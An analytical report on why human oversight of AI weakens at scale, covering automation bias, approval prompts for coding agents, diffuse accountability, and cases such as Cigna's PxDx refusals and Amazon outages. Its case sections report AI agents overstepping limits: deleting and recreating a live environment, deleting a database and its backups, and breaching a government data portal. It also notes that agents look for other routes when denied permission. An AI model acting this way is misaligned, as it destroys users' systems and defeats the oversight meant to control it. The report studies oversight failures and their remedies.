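Radiologists in that clinic looked for cancer themselves, whereas a claims reviewer starts with a decision the system has made. This introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Reviewers can make errors of omission, where they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as a forged receipt that the system accepted. They can also make errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by confirming a refusal that the policy document contradicts.

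*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Participants did a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the aid. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better overall. A NASA study, *Automation*, found that people with an aid did modestly better when it made no errors, so the harm came from its failures.

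Medical software shows the same trade-off. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. If the cases were otherwise alike, the software would reduce errors overall as long as it was wrong less than about 40% of the time. A firm can therefore gain from an AI system and still have reviewers who are poor at catching its mistakes.

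Experience only partly protects reviewers against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The rarity of errors cannot explain these drops, since almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

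### Losing the skill to judge

Bainbridge (1983) described a slower problem in industrial control rooms. An operator who monitors an automatic process must still know how to diagnose a fault and take over by hand, but these skills deteriorate without practice, and the operator gets less practice as the automation improves. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents, and add that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill.

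The original two reviewers at the claims desk presumably learned to judge claims by deciding them. Most of the 82 new ones might only see decisions the system has already made. After a few years, the insurer could have a large team that has plenty of time to review claims but knows too little to recognise an unusual mistake.

The evidence for this loss is weaker than for the other effects, at least for people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues base much of their case on other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts. A one-session experiment like Anthropic's cannot detect a loss that develops over months or years.

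### Fewer, larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan and ask the user to approve it. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. People might oversee agents better if they answered fewer, larger questions, but these rates alone don't show that they would.

The rejection rates do not prove this, because nobody planted dangerous plans to see how many users would catch. A user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that such disagreements are common. Developers stepped in most often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and less often because it was about to run a risky command (34%). A plan shows how the agent understands the task and intends to do it, so people reviewing it can raise their two most common objections.

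A good plan can still lead to a bad action. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Agents also adapt as they work. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that they look for another way to proceed when a user denies a permission.

Yan's experiment shows that cutting the number of prompts is not enough. One group of 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But when the assistant asked about an action beyond the user's request, these participants approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% among people who had to approve every action. The group that set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at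 a time. The comparison is imperfect, because participants who chose "never" did not see those prompts and Yan placed some later recruits directly in this group. Each prompt also still covered a single action, so the experiment does not rule out an advantage to approving whole plans.

The information in an approval request may matter more than how often requests appear. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. When asked when an agent should check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. An agent could ask for approval of its plan at the start, then again before the few actions that are hard to undo, showing their likely effects. This would fit the evidence better than asking people to approve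 a long series of bare commands.

### A second reviewer at the claims desk

The insurer could also have two people check every case, which would double the staff to about 168 reviewers. This works best when individual reviewers are already good. If each independently caught 13.6% of errors, together they would catch about 25%, and about 45 errors a day would get through instead of 52. If each caught 80%, together they would catch 96%, and only two or three errors a day would get through.

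Even this calculation is optimistic, because two reviewers who see the same AI decision are likely to miss the same things. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems the automation had failed to flag and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems.

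Searching in pairs has not solved the problem of rare targets either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done improved detection, and it also produced more false alarms. At the claims desk, a false alarm would mean overturning one of the system's 5,940 correct decisions a day. If reviewers overturned 1% of them, they would create about 59 new errors a day, almost as many as the system makes.

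## Why does it become unclear who is accountable?

Suppose the system at the claims desk wrongly refuses a claim for a burst pipe because it has classed the damage as a slow leak, which the policy excludes. A reviewer confirmed the refusal on a busy afternoon, the vendor had updated the model a month earlier, and the engineer who wrote the system's instructions has since moved to another project. When the customer asks who is responsible, the reviewer, the vendor and the engineer can each honestly point to someone else.

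Accountability for a decision has four parts: somebody knows they are responsible for it, can explain it, can change it, and faces consequences if it is wrong. In the pilot, the two reviewers and the engineer covered all four between them. In production, the parts can be split among employees, so that one can explain the refusal, another can reverse it, and a third gets the blame.

### How a system loses its owner

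A model can lose its owner when the pilot ends, because the people who built it move on to other work. Green (2026), in *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment*, relays an account from Rob Galbraith, a former insurance innovation leader. A company funds a project, data scientists build a model with experts from the business, and the pilot does well enough to launch. The model stays in use, but the project closes, the data scientists start another one, and the business experts go back to their regular jobs. Nobody in his account decides to abandon the model, but if it later needs monitoring or an upgrade, "you're kind of stuck". This is one man's experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

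The claims department then takes over a system it did not build. The department's head can say what the system is for, but not why it classified a burst pipe as a slow leak. To change the instructions, she may have to ask the IT department, which may have to ask the vendor. If the vendor has since changed the model, even the engineer's old explanation may no longer be correct. The claims department may not know about the update, and the vendor has never seen the claim.

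Staff who deal with customers can end up defending decisions they did not make. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers, including five in banking who had to explain to customers why an automated system had approved or refused their loans. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers still answer for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI. One banker said the system "kind of leaves us in the dark", according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), an essay on this and related research. The bankers wanted a way to report circumstances that the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

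Five bankers are too few to show how common this is. By contrast, the six doctors in the same study used AI for advice and made the final decision themselves. The claims desk reviewers are formally like the doctors, since they can overrule the system. But a reviewer who has only a few seconds per case, or who sees only the system's summary of the file, is in a position more like the bankers'.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) call such arrangements "fictional human oversight" in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*. A person appears to supervise the system but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. Nominal review is one result, but the term covers the whole arrangement around the reviewer. Hiring 82 more people would give each reviewer five minutes per case, but not the plumber's report or permission to overturn a refusal.

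Kasneci and Kasneci wrote a perspective piece with no new data, so they do not establish how widespread the problem is. They suggest ways to detect it, such as measuring how long reviews take, how many planted errors reviewers catch, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes. Fictional oversight also makes records misleading. The log lists a named person as having approved the refusal, so a manager who reads it a year later may assume that this person weighed the evidence.

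A useful record of the burst-pipe claim would show which version of the model produced the decision, which instructions it followed, what the reviewer saw, and who had approved the system for such claims. A pilot team can recall most of this. In production, an insurer without such a record cannot tell whether the update, the instructions or the reviewer caused the error, and everyone involved can favour the explanation that suits them.

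Even the words a firm uses for its AI may affect whether managers feel responsible for its work. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes an experiment in which Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues gave 1,261 HR and finance managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3, and the rest that they came from a human colleague called Alex. Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference.

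The label did matter among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of those surveyed. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that in this group, managers who thought the work came from Alex-3 caught about 16% fewer errors than those who thought it came from a tool. They were also more likely to ask somebody else to check the work, and they placed more of the responsibility on the AI. Results that appear only in a subgroup are often flukes, and this subgroup was small. If it made up 23% of the 813 usable responses, it had fewer than 200 managers, split between three labels.

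### Four accounts of where responsibility goes

Scholars have explained the loss of responsibility in several ways, some long before firms used AI agents. Their explanations lead to different conclusions about the burst-pipe claim.

So many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected two common solutions. One is to hold the person at the top responsible, even if they had little to do with the decision. The other is to hold the whole group responsible, which hides the differences between its members. He preferred to judge each official by what they contributed, and to ask whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

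At the claims desk, the engineer wrote ambiguous instructions, the vendor changed the model, a manager set the pace of review, and the reviewer confirmed the refusal. Under Thompson's approach, each may bear some responsibility, and an investigator with good records could work out how much. The reviewer might have a fair excuse if nobody had shown her the plumber's report, but the manager who decided what reviewers would see could not use the same excuse.

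The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that some cases leave nobody to blame. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The maker and the operator of a machine that learns from experience can't predict what it will do later, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible. Applied to the claims desk, his argument would be that nobody at the insurer or the vendor could have foreseen this particular mistake, so nobody is to blame, however complete the records are.

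This argument is less convincing for a claims desk than it sounds, because a test can show roughly how many claims the system will get wrong, even though nobody can predict which ones. Whoever puts the system into production accepts errors at about that rate. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) makes a related point about the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by principles it endorses. Firms that confuse the two meanings can blame a failure on the system's autonomy and draw attention away from the people who set its permissions and authorised its use.

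The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with the wrong person being blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a machine's failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention focused on the operators' errors, although the design of the systems had limited what the operators could understand and do.

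The reviewer who confirmed the burst-pipe refusal is in a similar position. Hers is the only name in the log, and if she is one of 84 reviewers, she handles about 71 cases a day. The insurer might record the case as reviewer error and send her for retraining, while the system continues to misread burst-pipe claims.

Efforts to make somebody accountable can create the same problem. SmarterArticles reports that MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group convened a panel of 29 AI experts, and 72% of them agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. The article on the panel's views recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, but also sharing responsibility among the developers, the firm deploying the system, and the people who define its use. At 6,000 decisions a day, the reviewers are the easiest people to name for individual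 decisions, but they have the least control over the system.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes "accountability sinks", arrangements in which nobody gets the blame. An accountability sink is often a rule or procedure that cuts people off from anyone who could change a decision about them. When an airline cancels a flight, for example, passengers can complain to the gate staff, but the staff are only applying a policy, and the complaints do not reach the people who wrote it. Davies argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

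If the customer with the burst pipe phones the insurer, the call handler may be able to read out the refusal but not reopen the claim. Blaming the handler would be unfair, and the people who could correct the system never hear about the call. The insurer treats the customer badly and also loses the information, so it may refuse the next burst pipe claim for the same reason.

Better records would help most if Thompson is right, because the responsible people exist and an investigator only has to find out what they did. If Matthias is right, even a perfect record would not identify anyone who deserves blame. Elish and Davies both describe front-line workers with little control, but in Elish's account the worker takes the blame, while in Davies's the worker's lack of power shields everyone else. Both can happen over the same claim. The reviewer can take the blame because they signed the refusal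 and look like the person who decided it, while the call handler can shield everyone else because they only passed it on.

### Is the insurer still liable?

A lawyer might reply that the customer does not need any of these theories. The insurer agreed to cover burst pipes, so wrongly refusing a claim breaks that agreement, whether an employee or a vendor's model made the decision. Managers also remain answerable for how they run the business. On this view, responsibility remains, and the problem is simply that the firm is badly organised.

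The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) supports the legal part of this objection. After a grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could book a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the website stating that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

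Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including C$651 in damages.

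The tribunal did not need to decide whether anyone could have predicted the chatbot's answer, so Matthias's gap did not protect the airline. The tribunal also did not need to find out who set up the chatbot, who tested it, or who could have corrected it. A firm can therefore lose a case without any employee learning that the problem was theirs to fix.

Liability also has little effect on a firm if few customers take legal action. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and was willing to bring a claim over a few hundred dollars. A customer who is told by letter only that the policy does not cover the damage has less evidence and may not suspect that the decision was wrong.

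The case is a limited precedent because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the dispute concerned misleading information from one company rather than a refused insurance claim. Medsker and Virmani expect the law to struggle more with AI agents, because many people contribute to what an agent does and none of them controls it alone. That seems a bigger obstacle when an insurer and its vendor argue over who should bear a loss than when a customer sues the insurer under a contract. The objection is mostly right about the customer's legal position, but it covers only one of the four parts of accountability. The insurer may face consequences, but it still needs an employee who knows they are responsible for the system and can explain and change what it does.

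### Whom firms would blame

Surveys differ on who is responsible for AI inside firms. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy, asked more than 3,400 of them who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports the answers of 514 chief information security officers asked which executive is accountable for AI governance. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) covers a survey of technology leaders by the software vendor 8x8, and Startups Magazine covers a survey of workers by Asana, another vendor.

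| Survey | Who answered | Person or group named most often | No one, or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA | Audit, security and privacy professionals | Board or executives (28%) | 20% don't know |
| Hinton, revenue under $1 billion | Security chiefs | Security chief (26%) | 15–19% say no single executive, depending on firm size |
| Hinton, $1 billion to $10 billion | Security chiefs | Chief information officer (38%) | as above |
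| Hinton, $10 billion or more | Security chiefs | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | as above |
| Kervin | Technology leaders | Chief information officer (52%) | no figure |
| Startups Magazine | Workers | End user (20%) | 39% |

The spread of answers is weaker evidence of confusion than it appears, because a survey would produce much the same spread if every firm had one clear owner but firms chose different people. The questions also differ, since an executive can be accountable for AI policy without being the person colleagues would blame for a bad decision. The last column is stronger evidence, because between 15% and 20% of the specialists could not name a responsible person or said there was none, as did about twice that share of ordinary workers.

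Even when it is clear who is accountable, that person may not have enough control. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) reports an IBM study of 2,000 senior technology executives. Two-thirds of the chief information officers and chief technology officers said they had to answer for AI systems they did not fully control. Executives have an obvious reason to say this, but Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch among bank staff, who are much less senior.

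### Who can stop the system

The power to change a decision includes the power to stop the system that makes it. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought it would take an hour at most, and 7% thought it would take longer. In Europe, ISACA (2026) found that 59% of 681 professionals did not know how quickly their organisation could do this.

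These figures do not mean that 56% of organisations cannot stop their AI, because a privacy specialist may not know about a switch that the engineers use every week. Among respondents who gave an estimate, about four in five expected to stop the system within an hour. But these are estimates rather than test results, and only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Another 39% did not know whether a documented process existed, according to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits from reporting such gaps.

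Only 43% of respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, and 27% had little or none.

If the vendor's update caused the insurer's system to treat every burst pipe as a slow leak, the insurer would want to stop it at once. With 6,000 decisions spread evenly over an eight-hour day, the system would decide another 750 claims for every hour staff spent finding out who was allowed to switch it off.

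## What happened where AI ran at scale without working oversight?

The two reviewers at the claims desk would have 7.2 seconds per case if they tried to check every case in production. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, reportedly took 1.2 seconds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal records and interviews with former staff. According to those records, Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. At 1.2 seconds each, that comes to about 100 hours of review, or two and a half working weeks for one person.

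Cigna disputes this account, and Amazon disputes reports that AI tools caused outages in its systems. Much of what outsiders know about either case comes from leaks, court filings and press statements, so the source of each claim matters.

### How PxDx refuses a claim

PxDx stands for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that justify each one. When a doctor bills for a vitamin D test, for example, software compares the diagnosis code on the bill with the list. Cigna pays automatically if the diagnosis is listed for that test, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

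In many states, a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One of those employees, a doctor, put the pace at about 50 refusals in ten seconds.

A few people signed most of the refusals. According to an internal spreadsheet, one director signed 121,000 in the first two months of 2022, another more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. At the claims desk's pace of five minutes per case and six hours a day, the three would have needed an average of almost five years each. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their PxDx cases.

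Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, gave an economic reason for it. Refusing a claim the usual way, with a review by a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about the same, so it was often cheaper to pay. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's file. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

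No doctor had been reading the nerve-test claims before the change either, but Cigna had been paying them, so it bore the cost of any mistakes. Once it began refusing them without a proper review, patients could bear that cost instead. An insurer can therefore make its oversight much less adequate without reducing review, by changing what happens to the cases nobody reads.

Appeals could not make up for the lack of review. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If people with valid claims appealed at the same rate as everyone else, 19 out of 20 wrong refusals would go unappealed.

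Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of those who did appeal, after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he was short of vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to find one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. More time per case would not necessarily have helped him, because the second doctor had looked at his case individually and still reached the wrong answer. The problem seems to have been the standard the doctor applied.

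His case does not show how many of the other refusals were wrong, and ProPublica did not estimate an error rate. Muney maintained that the system simply found claims Cigna had a right to refuse. If a company's rule is good, few of its decisions may be wrong even when they are reviewed carelessly, but without careful review the company cannot reliably tell whether the rule is good.

### What Cigna disputes

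Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software and "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". On its website, Cigna says it uses the process for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way, and refuses less than 1% of all its claims through PxDx. Cigna says nobody is denied care, because the patient has already had the treatment. The doctor can correct the code and resubmit the bill, and a doctor in Cigna's network should not pass the cost on to the patient.

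These figures are compatible with ProPublica's. If 300,000 refusals were 6% of the claims that PxDx checked, it checked about 5 million in two months and paid 4.7 million of them. That may benefit doctors who want quick payment. But the 94% figure doesn't measure how carefully the medical directors examined the other 6%.

Cigna also says the savings go to its clients, such as employers, not to its own profits. But Muney told ProPublica he was certain the system had improved Cigna's bottom line. The *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Cigna alleges that the company itself funded several of the plaintiffs' health plans, which would give it a direct interest in refusing their claims.

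Cigna is right that matching codes against a list is not AI in the usual modern sense, since the system learns nothing from data. Its claim that PxDx is not an algorithm, which Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to the lawsuit, is harder to accept, because most programmers would call a fixed procedure for sorting claims an algorithm. Because it does not learn, PxDx is better evidence about what can happen to human sign-off at high volume than about the mistakes that AI systems make. Cigna's doctors had an advantage over people who review a language model's output, because anyone with the list could work out why the software had flagged a claim.

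The main dispute is over what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It said medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Most people can read only about five words in 1.2 seconds. The figure and Cigna's description could both be true only if the directors judged many similar claims together, perhaps by reading the policy for vitamin D tests once and then approving fifty refusals with the same mismatch. That might be a reasonable way to check the rule, but the directors would not be reviewing each patient's claim.

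### What the court has decided so far

A US House committee and several regulators were already investigating when two Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, according to Healthcare Dive. More patients joined the lawsuit later. The plaintiffs argue that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary, and that Cigna let PxDx decide instead.

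In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to continue. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejects Cigna's argument that it had kept its promise because medical directors signed the refusals. In the judge's view, the plain language of the plans did not let Cigna leave the decision to software merely because a medical director "pushes the button". He also held that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law under which only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that doctors could not oversee the algorithm if they really spent 1.2 seconds on each request.

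The ruling matters to any firm that relies on a signature as proof of oversight, but it does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. At this stage of a case, a judge generally has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

Cigna won other parts of the ruling. The judge dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits. He also found that Cigna had never used PxDx to review the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including the lead plaintiff, Suzanne Kisting-Leung. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a separate letter and that Cigna had sent no such letter to these three, who offered no evidence to the contrary. A fourth plaintiff had received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but said he learned what Cigna was doing only when he read ProPublica's article. Patients evidently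 found it hard to tell how Cigna had reviewed their claims, which makes it hard for them to challenge a bad review.

The main factual question is still open. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By the time the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed to spend October 2026 to March 2027 arguing over whether the plaintiffs can represent other patients in a class action, and the trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut. The plaintiffs want the court to make Cigna change how it handles claims, but the 2025 ruling did not order any changes.

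### Amazon's cloud disruption

Cigna's doctors were at least supposed to see each refusal, but when an AI agent changes a live computer system, the change may take effect before anyone sees it. Something like this may have happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business.

GeekWire describes competing accounts of an AWS outage. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change an AWS system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

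Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error". A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. The spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before it takes any action. Amazon also said the same thing could have happened with any other developer tool, or with a person typing the commands.

Despite Amazon's angry tone, the two accounts could both be right. The Financial Times described what the agent chose to do, while Amazon explained why it was able to do it. As Amazon says, excessive permissions are dangerous in anyone's hands. But an engineer may have too much access for years without using it, whereas an agent trying to fix a problem may try whatever its permissions allow. The published accounts don't establish whether Kiro asked for approval before the deletion, so it is unclear whether somebody approved a bad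 action or had set the agent up not to ask.

Amazon said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted the company about it. The Financial Times also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

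Neither account is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro to customers and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Even so, Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, so a colleague must now agree before someone gets access to the live system. This is closer to system approval than to decision review, because the colleague considers who should have access and need not read every command. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. If it covers only people, an agent could still inherit its user's existing access.

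### Amazon's shopping site

In March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a single week, according to the Financial Times. During one of them, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their account information for six hours. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reporters found that an early version of an internal document for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site.

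Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon conceded that its systems had allowed the mistake to have a broader impact than it should have.

Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If an engineer changes a setting on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted even though the AI wrote no code. The periods also differ, since Amazon's statement covers a few outages over about a week, while the deleted line referred to a pattern over several months. The line may have been deleted to hide an embarrassing fact or to correct an error, and the reporting does not establish which.

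Reports of a new approval rule are also in dispute. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no such requirement. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that the company never adopted, or the newspaper may have misunderstood his email.

Such a rule would have burdened a smaller group of reviewers with more changes. Whether it would have helped in the wiki incident depends on what the senior engineer knew. An engineer who remembered that the page was out of date might have stopped the change, but one who only checked it against the written instructions would have approved it. There was already a person between the AI tool and the website, and that person trusted the advice. Amazon said it fixed the problem and updated its internal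 guidance, which addresses the source of the error more directly than a second approval would.

### Agents that damage or enter live systems

Cost Explorer and the shopping site both came back, but other failures are harder to reverse. In April 2026 an AI agent deleted a live service's database and its backups. Backups make mistakes in production easy to undo, as a sandbox does in a pilot, but only if the agent can't delete them too. A firm can reduce this risk by storing at least one backup where the agent's credentials don't work, or by delaying permanent deletion for a few days.

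It can also take a long time for the people affected to hear about a failure. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was still harmful because, for about three months, the government could not investigate the breach or decide whether to warn anybody. Faster review of the agent's actions might have prevented the breach, but only a duty to report incidents promptly would have addressed the delay.

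### Which remedy fits which failure

More human review would help in some of these cases, but it could waste money in others.

| Failure | How to recognise it | Possible example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded review | Reviewers have the right information but too little time | Cigna, if its directors were meant to judge each claim | Fewer cases per reviewer |
| Missing review | Nobody judges the case before the decision takes effect, even if somebody signs it | Cigna, on the former employees' account | A real check, or openly automated decisions with regular tests |
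| Excessive permissions | A person or agent can do more than the task requires | The AWS disruption and the deleted database | Narrower access and protected backups |

Cigna appears twice because the speed of its reviews does not show why they were so fast. If the directors were trying to judge each claim but had too many, Cigna could give them fewer. But Muney told ProPublica that PxDx refusals were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that". If that is correct, the process worked as its designers intended, and hiring more doctors would only have added people to sign the batches.

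A company could test which explanation is right by giving some reviewers ten times as long per case and planting a few wrong refusals among the cases. If those reviewers caught many more errors than their colleagues, lack of time was the problem. If they did no better, they might lack the patient's file or the authority to overturn a refusal, or they might not think catching errors was their job.

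Companies do not always need to add a reviewer where review is missing. Where the law allows, an insurer could decide that a simple rule for cheap tests is accurate enough to run by itself. It would then have to tell customers that software makes the decision, test the rule on claims that doctors have judged independently, and make appeals easy. Customers might still object, but they would know whom to argue with and about what. A doctor's signature makes the decision look like a medical judgement and gives the company less reason to test the rule.

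Narrower permissions work well against rare, destructive actions. An agent that has to fix a billing tool probably doesn't need to be able to delete the whole environment, so its owners can remove that power with little loss. Narrower permissions are much less useful for a system like PxDx, whose ordinary work is to pay or refuse claims, because a wrong refusal is within its permissions. The hypothetical insurer therefore needs both kinds of protection if its system can issue payments as well as decide claims. A payment limit would prevent one mistake from costing millions, but it wouldn't help a customer whose burst pipe the system has misclassified.

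The wiki incident at Amazon does not fit the table well. An engineer looked at the AI tool's advice before acting on it, and there is no sign that the engineer was overloaded. The advice was wrong because the tool relied on an outdated page. Amazon's admission about the broad impact suggests that tighter limits on how much a single change could affect would also have helped, whether or not an AI tool was involved.

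### How common such failures are

A handful of well-known failures can show that a kind of failure is possible and sometimes how it happened. Their frequency can't be estimated from these cases, because nobody has counted the similar systems that worked or the ones that failed without outsiders noticing.

These cases are unrepresentative because of how they became public. Cigna had used its system for more than a decade before reporters obtained the records. The disputes over Amazon's outages began with leaked documents and anonymous employees. Firms with loyal staff or poor records may have had worse failures that were never reported. Visible failures also attract more attention. More than 22,000 people reported problems with Amazon's site on the tracking service Downdetector, as Rogelberg notes, but a patient who receives a wrongful $350 bill may just pay it.

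Publicity can also make AI failures look more common than they are. Websites went down before anyone used AI to write code, but an outage is more newsworthy if an AI agent may have caused it. Reporters have little to write about when a claims department checks a sensible sample of its decisions and catches most of the serious errors.

Even an accurate count of failures is hard to interpret without knowing the share of changes made with AI. Suppose that one of four outages at Amazon involved an AI tool. If engineers used AI tools for half of all changes to the site, and the tools did not affect the risk, the expected number of outages involving AI would be two, so a single case would be no cause for alarm. If engineers used AI tools for only 2% of changes, one in four would look much worse. Amazon's statement does not include this share, and four incidents are too few to support a firm conclusion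 either way.

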